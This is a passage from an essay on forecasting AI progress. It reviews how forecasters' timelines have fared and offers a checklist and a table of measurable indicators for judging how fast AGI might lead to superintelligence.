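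Other forecasters were also too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that benchmark progress would speed up as much as it did. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano as saying that his most obvious mistake has been to expect slower progress.

Naam reaches nearly the opposite verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He looks at the longest real research tasks inside OpenAI, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at least 80% of the time. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Both verdicts could be right. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) notes that METR found a doubled pace on well-specified tasks, while Naam is describing messy ones. It also reports that some sceptics of METR's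 study have objected online that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. If they are right, higher spending explains part of the speed-up.

The forecasts have been unstable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. By November, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. One of their methods measures how much AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling. A speed-up that rises from 1.5 times to 2 times counts as one doubling, from 0.5 to 1, and three more doublings would make it 9 times. If each doubling takes six months instead of a year, the forecast date is much earlier.

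All of these scores are for forecasts of progress towards AGI. Nobody can yet score a forecast of the time from AGI to superintelligence, and a good record of forecasting results on mathematics benchmarks is only weak evidence of skill at predicting how fast AI will learn to run a hospital.

### Checking someone else's forecast

A reader can find most mistakes in a forecast by asking:

1. Which event starts the clock, which one stops it, and do both definitions stay the same throughout?
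2. Does the forecast assume that nobody deliberately slows down?
3. What probability does it give to an accelerating feedback loop, separately from how long the loop would take?
4. In the slowest field that the definition includes, how many rounds of feedback does the system need, and how long is each?
5. Which steps run at the same time? A forecast that adds four months of filming to two years of research has probably counted those months twice.
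6. Does the stated gap come from subtracting two medians?
7. How many of the supporting opinions rest on the same evidence?

A forecast of "superintelligence 18 months after AGI" might pass most of these checks but fail the fourth, because its definition of superintelligence includes medicine and its timetable doesn't allow time for even one clinical trial.

### Evidence that should change the estimate

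The thresholds in this table are judgements, but each is specific enough for someone to test.

| Measurement | Favours the fast case | Favours the slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in untrained sectors, as a share of the gain in trained ones | Above 50% | Below 10% |
| Experience needed to learn a new job, compared with a human trainee | Under 100 times as much | Over 1,000 times as much |
| Real-world score of a model trained on at least 90% synthetic data, compared with one trained on ordinary data | Within 5% after three generations | More than 20% lower, or falling with each generation |
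| Fall in errors during three months at a new workplace, without retraining by the developer | At least half | Less than a tenth |

When the small models practised in one environment, they gained about 41 percentage points there and 3 elsewhere, so 7% of the gain transferred. That is in the slow column, but the test that matters is of a frontier model that has practised in dozens of sectors. Christiano's freelance benchmark can't be used to measure transfer in such a model, because outsiders don't know which of the benchmark's jobs the developers trained for.

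The threshold for experience is based on Davidson's filming plan, which would yield 333 years of work per job. If a person needs three years to learn the job, that would be enough for a system that needed up to about 110 times as much experience. If the system needed 1,000 times as much, the plan would require 9,000 people for each job instead of 1,000, or nine million people for 1,000 occupations. The test should cover several unrelated jobs, including one with slow feedback.

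Synthetic training should be tested over several generations because its errors can build up. The final score should come from measured outcomes, such as whether a robot picked up the right item, since an AI grader might make the same mistakes as the model.

For deployment, halving errors every three months would cut them to a sixteenth in a year, which is about what the fast case requires. A 10% fall every three months would remove only about a third of them in a year.

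Some indicators would not help much in choosing between the forecasts. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, would presumably predict the same, so success would not show which of them was right. Failure would count against both, but more heavily against Kokotajlo.

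How far a result should move a forecaster depends on how much more likely the result is in one case than in the other. Suppose she gives the fast case 40% and the slow case 60%, then sees a result that is three times as likely in the fast case. Her odds go from 2:3 to 2:1, so the fast case rises to 67%, and her median drops from more than five years to less than three. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise the fast case to 86%. But a system that transfers well to untrained sectors will usually also need less data for each new job, so evidence of both should move her little further than evidence of one.
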